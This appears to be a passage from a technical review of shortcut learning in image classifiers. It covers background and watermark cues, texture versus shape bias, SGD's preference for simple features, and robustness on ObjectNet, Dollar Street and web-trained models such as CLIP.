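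Not all adversarial examples use predictive features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates those that do from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular trained model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the invisible features are, arguing that if they matched natural features, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone. Neither objection undoes the table's result that models can learn to classify ordinary pictures, with fair accuracy, from patterns nobody can see.

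### Swapping the backgrounds

Backgrounds are easier to study, because researchers can cut an object out and paste it somewhere else. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, and made several versions of each picture, including some with only the background or only the object. Models trained on backgrounds alone classified 40% to 50% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of that accuracy may come from the size of the hole left by the object, since a model trained only on cut-out objects still classified about 23% of the backgrounds correctly.

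This experiment shows how much information the backgrounds contain. To measure how much normally trained models depend on it, Xiao and colleagues pasted each object onto a background from another picture, of either the same class or a random class. Both versions have the same rough edges from pasting, so the difference in accuracy isolates the effect of a misleading background. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. The gap ranged from 6 to 14 points across the five ImageNet-trained models, and from 13 to 22 points across models trained only on the nine broad classes.

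Two of the paper's figures are harder to interpret. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a model answer with the background's class, but each object was tested on many backgrounds and one such error was enough to count. Xiao and colleagues also say that a model needs the background to classify about 35% of the pictures, meaning that it gets the original right but fails when the background is random. Some of those failures probably come from the cutting and pasting, since the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 96.2% on the unaltered pictures and 14 points lower when objects were pasted onto new backgrounds that fitted them.

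More accurate models were better at classifying images from the background alone, but they were also less easily misled by a wrong background, apparently because they had learned more about both objects and backgrounds. More recently, *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) finds that recognition declines steadily with semantic distance, which is roughly how unrelated an object is to its surroundings.

### The watermark on the cartons

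In the ImageNet class "carton", many training pictures have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that these watermarks contain the names of carton factories or their contacts. None of the validation pictures for the class has one. ResNet-50 recognises only 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% accuracy over all classes. Li and colleagues suggest that it had learned to rely on the watermark.

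They tested this by adding a transparent watermark of the Chinese word for "shortcut" to every validation picture. ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, or 20 more of the 50 carton pictures. Its accuracy over all classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the models in the study lost 10.7 points on average.

The rise on cartons is good evidence for the shortcut, since a watermark covers part of the object and should otherwise make it harder to recognise. The overall loss of 26.7 points is weaker evidence. ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%, so mistaking other objects for cartons seems to explain less than a third of the loss. Some of the rest may come from the watermark covering the object. Watermarks may also affect other classes, as *Mark My Words* (Bykov et al., 2023) reports.

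CLIP also got better at recognising cartons, by 12 to 16 points, when Li and colleagues added the watermark. It had never trained on ImageNet's labels, but some versions of it trained on LAION, where pictures of cartons often have watermarks too. The watermark almost never made CLIP mistake other objects for cartons. Averaged over all pictures, it raised the probability of "carton" by at most 0.03 percentage points.

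### A feeder without a hummingbird

Li and colleagues tested for one cue they had noticed in one class. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 classes for cues that make a model name the class even when the object is absent. They call these harmful spurious features.

For each class, the researchers split the evidence that a model uses into components with principal component analysis, which finds the main ways in which data vary. They then changed a plain grey image, within limits, to make one component as strong as possible. For one component of "hummingbird", the result looked like a bird feeder with no bird. They used a model trained to resist adversarial changes because an ordinary model would have produced meaningless noise.

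A researcher looked at ten components per class, each with its generated image and the five training pictures in which it was strongest. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After a second person had checked the results, 322 harmful features in 233 classes remained:

- Feeders are visible in about 15% of the "hummingbird" training pictures, with parts of them in another 15%. Models also answer "hummingbird" for feeders with bees on them, although "bee" is a class of its own.
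- Graffiti makes models answer "freight car".
- Eucalyptus and similar plants make them answer "koala".
- A jet of water makes them answer "fireboat", even when it comes from a fountain, which is another ImageNet class.

Ordinary validation accuracy can't reveal most of these mistakes, because the validation set has no class of empty feeders. Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 real photographs for each of 100 features, showing the feature but not the object. Their score is the chance that a model gives the class a higher probability for a random validation picture of the class than for a random picture of the feature alone. A perfect model scores 1, and one that can't distinguish the two scores 0.5.

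Large models trained only on ImageNet-1k scored between 0.80 and 0.88. A vision transformer, a network that compares patches across the whole picture, improved from 0.850 to 0.917 when it was first trained on the full ImageNet. Neuhaus and colleagues kept only photographs that at least two of four ImageNet classifiers misclassified, so these are not typical pictures of feeders or graffiti, and the scores are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a feeder misleads a model.

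A classifier limited to 1,000 labels also has no right answer for most of these pictures. ImageNet-1k has no class for feeders, so "hummingbird" may be the most sensible guess available. The full ImageNet does have classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, which may be why training on it helps. But ImageNet-1k does have a class for bees, so a missing label can't explain the error on the picture of bees on a feeder.

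### Traces of the camera

People can see feeders and watermarks when someone points them out. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied marks that are harder to see, which cameras and software leave in the pixels. For example, JPEG compression discards different detail depending on the quality setting, but images saved at several settings can look the same to a person.

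JPEG settings are only weakly associated with class in ImageNet. Cramér's V, which is 0 if two properties are unrelated and 1 if one fully determines the other, was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k and 0.067 in the full ImageNet. Still, models trained on the full ImageNet were better at recognising camera and processing settings, and those settings interfered more with their recognition of objects.

The two groups of models also differed in other ways, so the team deliberately strengthened the association between JPEG settings and classes. They defined 22 JPEG settings and assigned one to each ImageNet-1k class. Each training picture got its class's setting with probability p, and otherwise a random one. As p rose, a ResNet-50 trained on these pictures became better at detecting JPEG settings and worse at recognising objects in ordinary validation pictures. But its accuracy rose on validation pictures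 compressed according to the same rule, because it had learned to use a pattern that gives people no information about the object.

At p = 0, with no association left, the model could barely tell the settings apart, and it did worse at this than a model trained on the original pictures. This suggests that models pick up even the weak association in ImageNet-1k. The effect is small in the original dataset, and accuracy fell sharply only when the association was far stronger than any that Stojnić and colleagues measured there.

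They also looked at 40 million LAION pictures that still had their camera metadata. Photographs captioned as football tend to have longer focal lengths than those captioned as plots of land, and exposure times differ between birds and kitchens. The team trained three CLIP-style models on subsets where these associations between subject and camera settings were weaker, normal or stronger. The camera interfered most with recognition in the model trained on the strongest associations.

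### Texture against shape

People recognise objects mainly by their shape, and whether models do the same has been in dispute for years. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which the two cues conflict. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed 1,280 of these cue-conflict pictures to people and to four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan a picture with small filters. Both had to choose among 16 everyday categories. The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

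shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

When an image's shape and texture suggested different objects, people chose the shape over the texture 95.9% of the time. AlexNet did so 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%, so all four networks chose the texture more often than the shape.

The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. The network can therefore learn to use shape, but it has little need to on ImageNet. A modified ResNet-50 that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how they fit together, has the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet pictures. For the same design on the repainted pictures, the figure is 10%.

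Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the test. The "textures" often contained colours and pieces of outline. They filled the background as well as the object, so texture took up more space than shape. People answered by clicking icons that showed each category's outline, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut pictures into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, and used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They removed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and colour by converting pictures to greyscale. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 category names. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures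 as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, not texture. Their 6 by 6 shuffle supports this. It leaves the texture inside each piece intact, so a network that relied mostly on texture should have kept most of its accuracy, but the basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of it. But shuffling also creates new edges between the pieces, which could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to shape.

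The table also shows that the basic ResNet-50 lost 20% of its accuracy when the texture was smoothed, while people lost only 2%. The network may rely more on local shape than on texture and still rely on texture much more than people do. The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest, because they measure different things. Cue-conflict pictures test which cue a model follows when shape and texture indicate different classes, while removing a cue tests how well the model does without it. A model could follow texture when the cues conflict and still do well with shape alone.

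Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found a further weakness in the original pictures. When ImageNet-trained CNNs could choose from the full list of classes, on average they named the shape's class for 4% of the pictures and the texture's class for 21%. They named neither for about three quarters of the pictures, so the shape bias score is based on only about a quarter of their answers. The score also doesn't show how well a model uses each cue, because a model that gives 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one that gives 80% and 20%.

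Kim and colleagues made 6,000 new pictures, half from ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as clocks, and half from ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries. Each picture shows only the relevant cue. A model scores 1 if its first guess is the right class, 1/2 if its second guess is, 1/3 if its third is, and so on. Texture accounts for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score on this test, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures. But the new pictures never set the cues against each other, and the shape classes differ from the texture classes. A share of 0.49 means that ResNet-50 recognises both kinds of picture about equally well, and it could still favour texture when the two cues conflict.

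Newer models seem to depend less on texture. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether the internal representations of recent models separate an object from its background. For several of them, randomising the textures made no difference. The strong texture bias reported in 2018 may be a property of the CNNs and training methods of that time more than of image classifiers in general.

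### Where the cues came from

The carton watermarks almost certainly came from the web search. Sellers put the factory's name on their photographs of cartons, and a search for cartons finds their pages. The workers who checked the pictures had no reason to reject them, because each one showed a carton. The validation pictures, which came almost entirely from Flickr, have no such watermarks, so this shortcut lowers a model's accuracy even on ImageNet's own test. Differences in JPEG settings may have a similar origin if the pictures of a class come from a few websites that compress their files in the same way, but Stojnić and colleagues did not trace the differences to particular sites.

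Photographers' habits explain other cues. A feeder is a convenient place to photograph a hummingbird, and a football photographer stands far from the players and uses a long lens. These cues would probably remain if someone collected the pictures without a search engine. The effects of habit are hard to separate from what occurs together in the world, though. Koalas live in eucalyptus trees and freight cars attract graffiti, so even an automatic camera would record each pair together.

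The dependence on local shape comes more from how people train the models. Burgert and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50 with the same design and the same ImageNet classes. The version with modern training, which includes stronger alterations of the pictures and a longer schedule, kept 62% of its accuracy under the 6 by 6 shuffle, while the other kept 28%. Texture bias depends on both the training method and the training pictures, since repainting the pictures also changed it greatly.

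Neuhaus and colleagues attribute the features they found mainly to the training set, because models of very different designs share them. That is plausible, although they partly selected their pictures for agreement among four classifiers. The background results show that the training data don't fully determine which cues models use. Models trained on all of ImageNet depend less on backgrounds than models trained only on its pictures of the nine broad classes. Xiao and colleagues tested whether the larger number of pictures or the finer classes explained this. More pictures made no noticeable difference to the gap, and finer classes reduced it by only 2.3 points, so the cause remains unknown.

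### Why training favours simple cues

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly its outputs match the labels. Ilyas and colleagues illustrate this with a model that adds up features f, each multiplied by a weight w, plus a constant b. Its loss is

loss = −E[y · (b + sum of w · f(x) over all features)]

A feature can lower this loss only through its usefulness, E[y · f(x)]. The formula doesn't distinguish between an ear, a feeder and an invisible pattern, so training gives weight to any feature that correlates with the label.

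This explains why models use shortcuts in addition to the intended features, but not why they sometimes use them instead. Part of the answer is that models learn simple features first. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove this for a small artificial problem. Each example is a list of numbers that are +1 or −1. The label is determined by the first two:

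y = −x₁ · x₂

The label is +1 if the two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal. The third number, x₃, is the shortcut. It equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples and the opposite of the label in the rest. The other numbers are random noise.

Neither x₁ nor x₂ alone predicts the label. When x₁ is +1, the label is +1 half the time, so E[y · x₁] = 0, and the same holds for x₂. For the shortcut x₃, E[y · x₃] = 1 − 2λ, which is 0.8 if one example in ten is an exception. Training moves the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. At the start, a weight on x₃ alone reduces the loss, while x₁ and x₂ help only in combination. The network therefore learns the shortcut first, and LaBonte and Muthukumar show that its weight on x₃ grows exponentially.

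Once the network has learned the shortcut, it has less reason to learn the real rule. A simplified calculation shows how much less. With the logistic loss, a standard measure for two classes, each example affects the next step in proportion to 1 − q, where q is the probability that the model gives to its correct label. At the start q is 0.5 for every example, so the average is also 0.5. A model that has learned only the shortcut, with the best possible weight on it, gives the correct label a probability of 1 − λ in ordinary examples and λ in exceptions. The average is now

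(1 − λ) · λ + λ · (1 − λ) = 2λ(1 − λ)

If one example in ten is an exception, this is 0.18, about 36% of the starting value. If one in a hundred is, it is about 0.02, or 4%. The push towards using the product x₁ · x₂ would be that much weaker even if the product were a ready-made feature, and a real network must also learn to compute it.

LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem covers the extreme case, in which exceptions become ever rarer as the lists of numbers grow longer. They train the network on at least roughly as many examples as it would need to learn the rule if there were no shortcut. Its accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions, so it has learned only the shortcut. Their preliminary evidence suggests that if the share of exceptions stays fixed, the network eventually learns the rule too but never forgets the shortcut, and uses separate groups of neurons for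 each.

The theorem applies to a two-layer network trained on artificial data, so it can't predict what a large model learns from photographs. The case with a fixed share of exceptions is probably closer to ImageNet, where most hummingbird pictures show no feeder. Models trained on ImageNet recognise hummingbirds, but they also respond to feeders when no hummingbird is present.

Stojnić and colleagues saw a related pattern inside ResNet-50, which processes a picture in five blocks of layers. JPEG settings were easy to read from the network's internal values after two blocks. In the network trained on ordinary ImageNet, this information began to fade after the third block, as if later layers had learned to discard it. In a network trained on images whose JPEG settings were strongly tied to their classes, the information became clearer in the later blocks instead.

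### Real regularities and the choice of task

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that, to a classifier, a tail or an ear is no more natural than any other equally predictive pattern, so they call adversarial examples "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon". The invisible features in their experiment work on new pictures, and they seem wrong only because of people's idea of which pictures count as similar.

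Many visible cues are real regularities too. A hummingbird is more likely where there is a feeder, and fish are usually in water. Xiao and colleagues note that people also use the setting to recognise things, especially when the object is blurred. Burgert and colleagues found that models rely heavily on texture in aerial photographs, where a class may be a kind of field or a residential area, and few people would call that a mistake. In Stojnić and colleagues' tests, the models most sensitive to camera traces were better at detecting AI-generated pictures. Whether a cue is a shortcut therefore depends partly on what someone wants the model to do.

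ImageNet's labelling process partly settles which cues are acceptable, because workers in the CONTAINS task had to judge whether the object itself was in the image. By that standard, an empty feeder is not a hummingbird, and a carton without a factory's name is still a carton. A model may reasonably treat a feeder as evidence that the small blur beside it is a hummingbird, but it goes wrong when it predicts "hummingbird" from the feeder alone. Neuhaus and colleagues classify a feature as harmful when it is enough on its own to produce the prediction.

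The labels can't always convey that standard to a model. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's problem, if λ is 0, the rule and the shortcut give the same answer for every training example, so a model that learns only the shortcut makes no errors on the training data. Someone has to add information that distinguishes the two, for example pictures that show the cue without the object or the object without the cue.

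People can't easily supply such pictures for cues they can't see, or even judge whether those cues are reasonable. Ilyas and colleagues point out that as long as a model relies on invisible features, an explanation of its answers can't be both understandable to people and faithful to how the model works. Someone might therefore reject these features even for a task where they improve accuracy.

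## How do models fare on pictures gathered another way?

A cue that comes from the way people collected a dataset is dependable only on pictures collected in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier goes by the object in 80% of pictures, getting 85% of them right, and by the background in the other 20%. If the background points to the right class in 95% of the dataset's pictures, the classifier's overall accuracy is

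0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 87%

A phone app or a household robot meets objects in less typical places. If the background points to the right class only 40% of the time there, the same classifier scores

0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 76%

Researchers can't detect this loss with ImageNet's validation set, because its pictures passed through much the same searches and checks as the training pictures. They have to test models on pictures that differ from the training pictures, a difference called a distribution shift. ImageNet-V2 and LAIONet both provide one, but they still consist of photographs that someone chose to put online.

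### Photographs taken to order

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid 5,982 Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects in their own homes, instead of using existing photographs. An app displayed the name of an object and randomly assigned one of four rooms, one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations. An animated block on the phone's screen showed how to turn the object. Workers saw no example pictures, because examples might have led them to pick a typical-looking chair or teapot.

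The team collected 95,824 pictures and kept 50,000, covering 313 kinds of household object. Nearly a quarter of the pictures collected showed an object on a screen, because workers who did not own the object had photographed an image of it. The team removed these partly because they were very easy for models to recognize, perhaps because the screens showed ordinary web photographs.

Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet classifiers, dating from 2012 to 2018, on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet-1k. All six scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet-50, got 29% right on ObjectNet. Models that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap showed no sign of narrowing.

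### What made the pictures hard

Barbu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the random backgrounds, viewpoints and rotations. ResNet-152's accuracy differed between the best and worst conditions by about 15 points for backgrounds, 15 for viewpoints and 20 for rotations. When they kept only the best conditions, accuracy returned to nearly its ImageNet level.

But the way they calculated these gaps inflates them. They ranked the backgrounds separately within each class and then averaged over classes, so the highest-scoring background in each class always came first, even if it scored highest by chance. A shared class has about 164 pictures, or 41 per background. At an accuracy of 29%, chance alone would put the best of four backgrounds about 15 points above the worst, and the best of three viewpoints about 10 points above the worst. Both figures would be a little lower in practice because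 accuracy varies between classes. Much of the reported background effect could therefore be noise. The 40-to-45-point drop does not depend on this calculation.

A second experiment tested whether ObjectNet was hard merely because its pictures looked unfamiliar, for example because they were taken with phones. The team retrained ResNet-152's last layer on some ObjectNet pictures and tested it on others. Eight pictures per class raised its accuracy on the shared classes from 29% to 39%, and 64 per class raised it to 50%. On 11 other datasets, eight pictures per class had typically added about 37 points. That comparison is a little unfair, since ResNet-152 already knew the shared classes and had less to learn. But with all 313 classes, 64 pictures per class brought it to only 31%, so a superficial difference in style probably wasn't the main problem.

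Clutter was part of the problem. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, drew a box around the named object in all 18,574 pictures of the shared classes and gave models only the contents of the box. This raised their accuracy by 20 to 30 points, and one model's accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. But Borji's code gave lower scores on the whole pictures than Barbu and colleagues had published. Compared with the published scores, the gain was only 10 to 15 points, so most of the drop remained. The gain may have come from removing the surroundings or from making the object larger, since cropping does both.

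Some of the pictures are hard for people too. Borji found objects half hidden by the hand holding them, objects in very dim light and a few with wrong labels. Barbu and colleagues estimated human accuracy at around 95% from a preliminary test in which seven people named the objects they saw in each scene. ObjectNet has its own selection biases, since it contains only objects that a worker owns, can lift and can turn over safely.

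### Where models stand on ObjectNet now

The best image-text models no longer show the drop. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested their model of that name and several others zero-shot, meaning the models classified pictures from the class names alone, without training on labelled examples.

| Model | ImageNet-1k | ObjectNet, 113 shared classes | ObjectNet, all 313 classes |
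|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, base | 78.2% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| SigLIP 2, large | 83.1% | 84.4% | 73.2% |
| SigLIP 2, giant | 85.0% | 88.0% | 78.1% |
| InternVL-C | 83.2% | 80.6% | 67.2% |
| Perception Encoder, base | 78.4% | 71.9% | 58.3% |
| Perception Encoder, large | 83.5% | 84.7% | 74.3% |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 85.4% | 88.2% | 79.0% |

Part of the rise from 29% to 88% comes from an easier test. A zero-shot model normally chooses only among the names of the classes being tested, here 113, while an ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000. Bolya and colleagues also point out that testing only the shared classes favours models that are good at ImageNet's classes in particular. Their largest model still gets 79% right when it has all 313 classes to choose from.

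A model first trained without captions can also do well on ObjectNet. DINOv3's developers trained it on pictures alone and added a text encoder afterwards. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 80.5% for this combination, against 84.4% for a SigLIP 2 model of similar size.

### Household objects around the world

ObjectNet varied the position of objects, but only in the homes of people with a smartphone and a Mechanical Turk account. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues tested five publicly available recognition systems on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday household items. The photographs came from 264 homes in 50 countries, according to VentureBeat's *Major object recognition systems favor people with more money*. DeVries and colleagues found that accuracy was about 10% lower for households earning under $50 a month than for those earning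 over $3,500.

DeVries and colleagues think the systems failed mainly because the same kind of item, such as dish soap, looks different and appears in different surroundings from one home to another. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) compares annotations of the pictures to identify these differences. Between low-income and high-income homes, kitchen sinks differ most in shape, pose and background, and nappies differ most in colour, shape and texture.

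The researchers suspected that English-language searches had filled the training sets with pictures from Europe and North America, VentureBeat reported. ImageNet's team also searched in other languages, but a search can only find photographs that someone has posted. *The Dollar Street Dataset* describes a later release of the collection, whose 38,479 pictures include some from homes with no internet access and monthly incomes as low as $26.99. Few such homes are likely to appear on a photo-sharing site.

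Newer models have improved less on Dollar Street than on ObjectNet. In Bolya and colleagues' tests, the giant version of SigLIP 2 beats the base version by 14.4 points on ObjectNet's shared classes but by only 3.4 on Dollar Street, where it reaches 59.3%. Their own largest model scores highest on Dollar Street, at 62.3%. Wrong or overly general labels may lower these scores. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) relabels Dollar Street by what each object is used for, correcting earlier mistakes and giving culturally specific items their own names.

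These models can do well on pictures from many countries. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports zero-shot accuracies of 91% to 95% on GeoDE, a set of object photographs requested from people on six continents, but only 50% to 55% on Dollar Street. The two sets differ in classes and labels as well as in the households they cover, so income alone may not explain the difference. The accuracy gap between income groups is only slightly smaller for SigLIP 2 than for its predecessor.

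*STAMP* (2026) suggests that general progress in models will not close that gap. It proposes a way to predict how models will rank on new kinds of picture and tests it on 1,600 Dollar Street pictures. The models it ranks highest do better for every income group but gain more points for richer households. Changing the training pictures seems to help more directly. *Classification Drives Geographic Bias in Street Scene Segmentation* (2024) cites earlier experiments in which models trained on both ImageNet and GeoDE recognised Dollar Street objects better across regions than models trained on ImageNet alone.

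### Effective robustness

Stronger models tend to do better on every test set, so a high score on ObjectNet does not show that a model depends less on ImageNet's cues. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore compared each model with what its ImageNet accuracy would predict. They plotted ordinary ImageNet classifiers by their accuracy on ImageNet and on a new test set, and fitted a curve, β, through the points. A model's effective robustness is

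accuracy on the new set − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

A model on the curve scores 0, however accurate it is. A positive score means the model loses less accuracy on the new pictures than an ordinary classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy would.

The figures for ImageNet-V2 give a rough example. AlexNet scored 56.5% on ImageNet and 44.0% on ImageNet-V2, and PNASNet scored 82.9% and 72.2%. A straight line through these two points has a slope of 28.2 / 26.4, or 1.07. Bolya and colleagues' largest model scores 85.4% on ImageNet, which is 2.5 points more than PNASNet. The line predicts

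72.2 + 1.07 × 2.5 ≈ 74.9%

on ImageNet-V2. The model actually scores 80.2%, so its effective robustness is about 5.3 points. Researchers often fit the line to log-odds instead, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. With log-odds, the same two classifiers predict 75.5% and the effective robustness is 4.7 points. A proper fit would use many classifiers, but the answer would probably be similar, since the ranking of models on ImageNet-V2 follows ImageNet closely.

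Label bias can distort this measure. A classifier trained on ImageNet's labels gets some of its ImageNet accuracy by repeating labels that are wrong or arbitrary. It loses those points on a new set with better labels, so a zero-shot model that never had them looks more robust by comparison. The distortion is probably small, because correcting ImageNet's labels changed SigLIP 2 giant's accuracy relative to EfficientNetV2-XL's by about one point. It should be smaller still on ImageNet-V2, whose labels came from the same procedure as ImageNet's.

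### Why CLIP scored well

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models and found that most techniques for making models robust gave them no effective robustness on natural pictures. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, though it helped only in some cases. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, had far higher effective robustness than earlier models. But it differed from an ImageNet classifier in several ways at once. It was trained on more pictures, from different sources, and it learned to match them with captions instead of predicting labels.

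Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separated these explanations in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*. They built ImageNet-Captions, which pairs about 450,000 of ImageNet's training pictures with the recovered Flickr texts that Shirali and Hardt later used. A CLIP-style model trained on these pairs was no more robust than a classifier trained on the same pictures with their labels. They concluded that CLIP's robustness came mainly from the greater variety of its training pictures, with little or no contribution from the captions, the training method or the amount of data.

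Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, compared CLIP-style models trained on six web sources, including Flickr pictures, Shutterstock and LAION. Each source gave good robustness on some test sets and poor robustness on others. A model trained on a mixture of sources was usually less robust than one trained only on the best source in that mixture, so using many sources is not enough to make a model robust.

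CLIP might also do well because the web contains pictures much like those in the test sets. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment that counts against this explanation, in which CLIP remained strongly robust after researchers removed the training pictures most similar to the test pictures. Their own study tested a different kind of robustness, whether a model can learn rare classes as well as common ones. They trained CLIP-style models on equal-sized subsets of LAION and found that more variety within each class made accuracy depend less on how common the class was. Fuller captions also helped, so captions may matter for rare classes even if they add nothing on the shifts Fang and colleagues studied.

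The training method has begun to matter as well. Bolya and colleagues changed how they trained a CLIP model while keeping the same 2.3 billion training pictures and computing budget. For example, finishing the training on larger versions of the pictures added 0.5 points on ImageNet but 1.4 on an average of six test sets, including ImageNet. Heavier random cropping and brightness changes, along with mirror images, added 2.4 points on ObjectNet.

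These gains are not necessarily effective robustness. In their tests, a larger version of the same model typically gains about two points on ObjectNet for every point on ImageNet, so some changes may produce only the ObjectNet gain expected from higher ImageNet accuracy. Still, this is unlikely to explain a change that adds almost three times as much on the average as on ImageNet, and "data determines" now looks too strong.

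### Animals on the wrong background

Web pictures have their own regularities, which a test built around ImageNet's shortcuts may miss. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) looked for cues that CLIP had learned from the web. They sorted photographs of animals by background and, for each kind of animal, kept one background on which a CLIP model did well and another on which it did much worse. In the resulting test set, CounterAnimal, the model recognises, for example, about 98% of polar bears on snow but about 71% on grass.

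Other CLIP models, including ones with different designs and training data, also did worse on the second group of backgrounds, while ImageNet classifiers were less affected. The drop was smaller for larger models and for models trained on better-filtered data.

The comparison favours ImageNet classifiers, because the team chose backgrounds on which CLIP failed. A similar set chosen for an ImageNet classifier's failures would probably make CLIP look better. The selection less easily explains why CLIP models trained on other web data have trouble with the same backgrounds. Those models probably learned the same association between animal and background, since most photographs of polar bears on the web show snow or ice.

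For pictures of people, researchers have traced such associations to the training data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic methods to label the perceived gender of people in nearly 200 million bounding boxes, then counted how often each gender appeared alongside particular words in the captions. These counts linearly explain 60% to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. Models learn this kind of bias from what people post and how they caption it, even when nobody searches for images by class name.

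### Telling web collections apart

Neural networks can often identify which web collection a picture came from, which would be impossible if the collections were all fair samples of the world's pictures. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated a 2011 experiment by training a network to identify whether a picture came from YFCC, Conceptual Captions or DataComp, three large web collections. It was right on 84.7% of new pictures, against 33.3% for guessing. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) point out in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that in the same study, 20 human experts were right only 45.4% of the time, while a tiny network with 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

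A network that small is unlikely to understand much of what a picture shows, so Saleknia and Sabokrou looked for a simpler explanation. The three collections store their pictures at different sizes. Researchers resize every picture to the same size before training, and resizing leaves faint traces that depend on the original resolution. Networks could tell collections apart by these traces even in computer-generated patterns with no recognisable content.

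Saleknia and Sabokrou then tried to measure differences in content alone. They represented each picture with DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. DINOv2 learns to give similar representations to different crops and sizes of the same picture. They grouped the pictures into as many clusters as there were collections and checked whether the clusters matched the collections. The match was barely better than chance, so they concluded that differences in content are much smaller than the 84.7% suggests.

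Resolution clearly explains some of the network's success, but the clustering test could miss real differences. Suppose two collections each contain equal numbers of dogs and cars, but one shows them all in cities and the other in the countryside. If dogs and cars differ more than the settings do, two clusters will separate dogs from cars. The clusters would then match the collections no better than chance, although anyone who noticed the setting could tell the collections apart perfectly. Liu and He also found that their network had learned features useful for recognising objects, which it would hardly have learned from traces of resizing alone.

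A model that can identify which collection a picture came from isn't necessarily biased in naming objects. If every class in a collection has the same mix of resolutions, traces of resolution don't help a model predict the class, so training doesn't encourage it to use them. They become a shortcut when resolution varies with the class, as JPEG settings do slightly in ImageNet.

### Toys, drawings and crops

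Some pictures in ImageNet itself show a representation of an object, such as a toy, drawing or sculpture, rather than the real thing. Volkov and colleagues marked these representations in ReImageNet. On the 410 single-label pictures of this kind, EfficientNetV2-XL scores 9.8 points below its average for all single-label pictures. The drop is 4.2 points for EVA-02, between 3.7 and 4.2 for the SigLIP models, and between 1.3 and 2.3 for the three multimodal language models.

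With 410 pictures, a difference of two points could easily be chance, so the multimodal language models may lose no accuracy. But they start from a lower level, and EVA-02 still gets 87.3% of these pictures right, against 75.6% for GPT-5.4. Some of the pictures also aren't unusual for their class. Every picture of a triceratops, for example, is a representation. Volkov and colleagues suggest that learning from language helps models generalise to stylised pictures. Another possibility, based on Fang and colleagues' results, is that models trained on web pictures have seen more toys and drawings.

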